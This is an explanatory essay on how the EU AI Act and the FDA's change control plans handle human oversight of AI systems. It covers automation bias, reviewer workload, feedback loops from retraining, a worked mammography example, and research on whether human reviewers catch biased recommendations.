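The only cognitive bias the law names is automation bias, and it doesn't mention vigilance decrement, habituation or the low-prevalence effect. The law requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which may not protect them from it. In the trial of doctors with 20 hours of AI training, wrong advice from a language model still reduced the quality of their reasoning.

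Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. But the law doesn't limit how many decisions one person may review, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

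Suppose a recruiter has six working hours to review 400 rejected applications, or 54 seconds for each. The recruiter may be qualified, trained and entitled to overrule the system, but still have no time to read the applications. A regulator could argue that this workload denies the recruiter the "necessary support", but the text doesn't settle this.

Dividing the duties between the provider and the deployer creates another difficulty, because both influence how much people rely on the system and neither can fix the other's mistakes alone. The provider decides whether recruiters see the system's recommendation before they have formed an opinion. The deployer sets the workload and decides what happens to recruiters who often disagree with the system.

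Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in police, migration or border work where this is disproportionate under the law. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

Outside the high-risk category, employers have a weaker duty, which also covers coding agents. The Omnibus requires them to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee a particular level of it.

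The Commission must issue guidelines on these articles, but the Omnibus sets no date for doing so. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard that covers human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own guideline on Article 14. The guideline refers to the original 2024 law, but the Omnibus didn't amend Article 14.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

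Article 15 covers systems that continue to learn after release. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the law, gives the example of a hiring assistant biased against one group of applicants. If the developer retrains it on its own results, the bias can grow.

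Having a person approve each result doesn't necessarily break this loop. If a recruiter accepts nearly every recommendation, training on the recruiter's decisions is almost the same as training on the system's own output. A developer can find out how independent the decisions are by having recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the system's recommendations.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must set out how it will do this in a monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. Under the Omnibus, it must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template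 by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Which changes require a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of hiring and credit systems do this check themselves. Medical software that counts as high-risk follows the procedure for medical devices, which involves an outside body.

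A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the law, this covers a change in the system's intended purpose and a change that may affect whether the system complies, such as a new software architecture. If a system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications when the provider defined them beforehand and the first assessment covered them.

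The recital describes such learning as "automatically adapting", which may not fit a model that engineers retrain and test by hand. But the law's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment. A provider that plans to retrain a model regularly should therefore describe those plans in the original documentation, whichever rule applies.

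### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US law has a similar but more detailed arrangement for medical devices. Normally, a developer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The developer can then make the planned changes without a new submission if it follows the agreed method.

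Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a developer's plan for changing a device's AI software has three parts: a description of the intended changes, an explanation of how the developer will develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their expected benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

A hypothetical program marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It detects 900 of 1,000 cancers in a test set that the developer never uses for training. The plan allows the developer to retrain the model every quarter on new images from the same types of X-ray machine. A new version may go into use only if the 95% interval for the change in its detection rate is entirely above −2 percentage points. The plan has a similar rule for false alarms.

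In the first quarter, the new version finds 35 cancers that the original missed and misses 30 that the original found. It therefore detects 905, a gain of 0.5 points. Because both versions examined the same images, the uncertainty depends on the 65 cancers on which they differ. The approximate 95% interval is

0.005 ± 1.96 × √65 / 1,000,

or −1.1 to +2.1 points, so the version passes. In the second quarter, the new version finds 25 additional cancers and misses 40 that the original found. The change is −1.5 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +0.1, so the developer can't release it under the plan.

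The developer should always compare each new version with the original. If the developer compared it only with the previous version, a version that was really 0.4 points worse would pass about half the time. Eight such losses in two years would add up to 3.2 points. Cursor could miss a similar gradual decline by comparing only successive versions.

A new type of X-ray machine would fall outside this plan. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives such an upgrade as an example of a change in input data that can alter a model's results. The paper also notes that a model's own outputs can change the data it later receives.

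The mammography program could do this through its training labels. Suppose it fails to mark 100 cancers in the new images. If specialists detected 39% of them with the AI and 71% without it, as in the British eye-tracking experiment, 61 would be labeled healthy in the next training set, compared with 29 without the AI. The difference may be smaller in practice, but retraining would still teach the model to repeat some of its misses.

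The developer could correct most of these labels by waiting to see which women develop symptoms, but this takes two or three years, so a model retrained every quarter would learn about healthy tissue mainly from old images. Alternatively, the developer could pay specialists to read a sample of recent images without AI. The developer can commit to one of these methods in the plan's section on data and testing, where the FDA can examine the choice before any retraining begins.

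### What the two approaches check

If the same program went on sale in the EU after 2 August 2028, its provider could also include quarterly retraining in the first assessment. Both sets of rules therefore allow planned changes, but the EU law adds duties for the hospital that uses the program.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining | No new assessment if the first one covered it | No new submission if the developer follows the plan |
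| Change outside the plan | New assessment if it may affect compliance or changes the purpose | New submission if the change is significant |
| Duties towards overseers | Hospital must assign trained, competent people and support them | None in the plan itself |
| After release | Provider and hospital must monitor the system | Developer must test each version as agreed |
| Reviewers' detection rate | No express duty to measure it | No express duty to measure it |

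The EU duties may narrow for medical devices. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

A regulator could still argue that the AI Act requires some measurement of reviewers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, and Article 72 requires the provider to check that this remains true. It's hard to see how a provider could do so without knowing whether overseers notice faults. But the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires in the instructions describe the system, not the people using it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and predicts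 that compliance tests will be complex.

The FDA comes closer to measuring reviewers in its rules for some types of software that mark suspicious findings. These rules have required a study, before release, of how well doctors read images with the software's help. The study measures detection only once, and only for the doctors who took part. A change control plan could require another such study after retraining, but it can also rely on tests of the software alone. In the example above, the new version could pass every test while doctors who had learned the old version's weaknesses overlooked the new one's.

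### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. They generally let an agency use an algorithm as long as a person can check or overrule it. Green argues that people can't do this reliably, because they often follow wrong advice and also overrule correct advice. The requirement therefore provides little protection, but it makes a flawed algorithm appear safe to use. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person overseeing the algorithm instead of the agency that chose it or the company that sold it.

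Several experiments from 2025 support the first part of this argument. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect. Improving the recommendations therefore did more to reduce discrimination than having a professional check them.

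*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) found a similar effect among 528 people choosing job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The decisions were simulated, so no applicant could lose a job, but people filling real vacancies may have less time for each decision.

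Task design also affects how well people oversee a system. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, presumably because approving was less work. Article 14 lets overseers overrule a system, but doesn't require overruling it to be as easy as agreeing.

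Green's conclusion doesn't hold for every system. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers even though wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists. The law should require evidence of how the person and the system perform together, under conditions close to those they will work in.

Green proposes something like this. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the institution instead of the individual overseer.

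In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions around this weakness. He borrows principles from democratic government, where nobody has to assume that officials are always competent or well-intentioned. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms and share important decisions with others, and people could challenge the outcome. Limited terms and shared decisions have the same drawbacks as rotating reviewers and adding second readers.

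The simplest evidence requirement would have deployers report a detection rate, measured for example with planted test items, and a false alarm rate. A large bank could do this with data it already collects. A clinic with two doctors would need many months to get a useful figure, so providers might have to combine results from several clinics. A regulator would also have to check the planted items, because a company could otherwise meet any target by choosing easy ones.

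In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. Some overseers may therefore notice a discriminatory recommendation and approve it anyway. Article 26 requires the deployer to give them the authority to reject it, but they also need to know that their employer wants them to use that authority.
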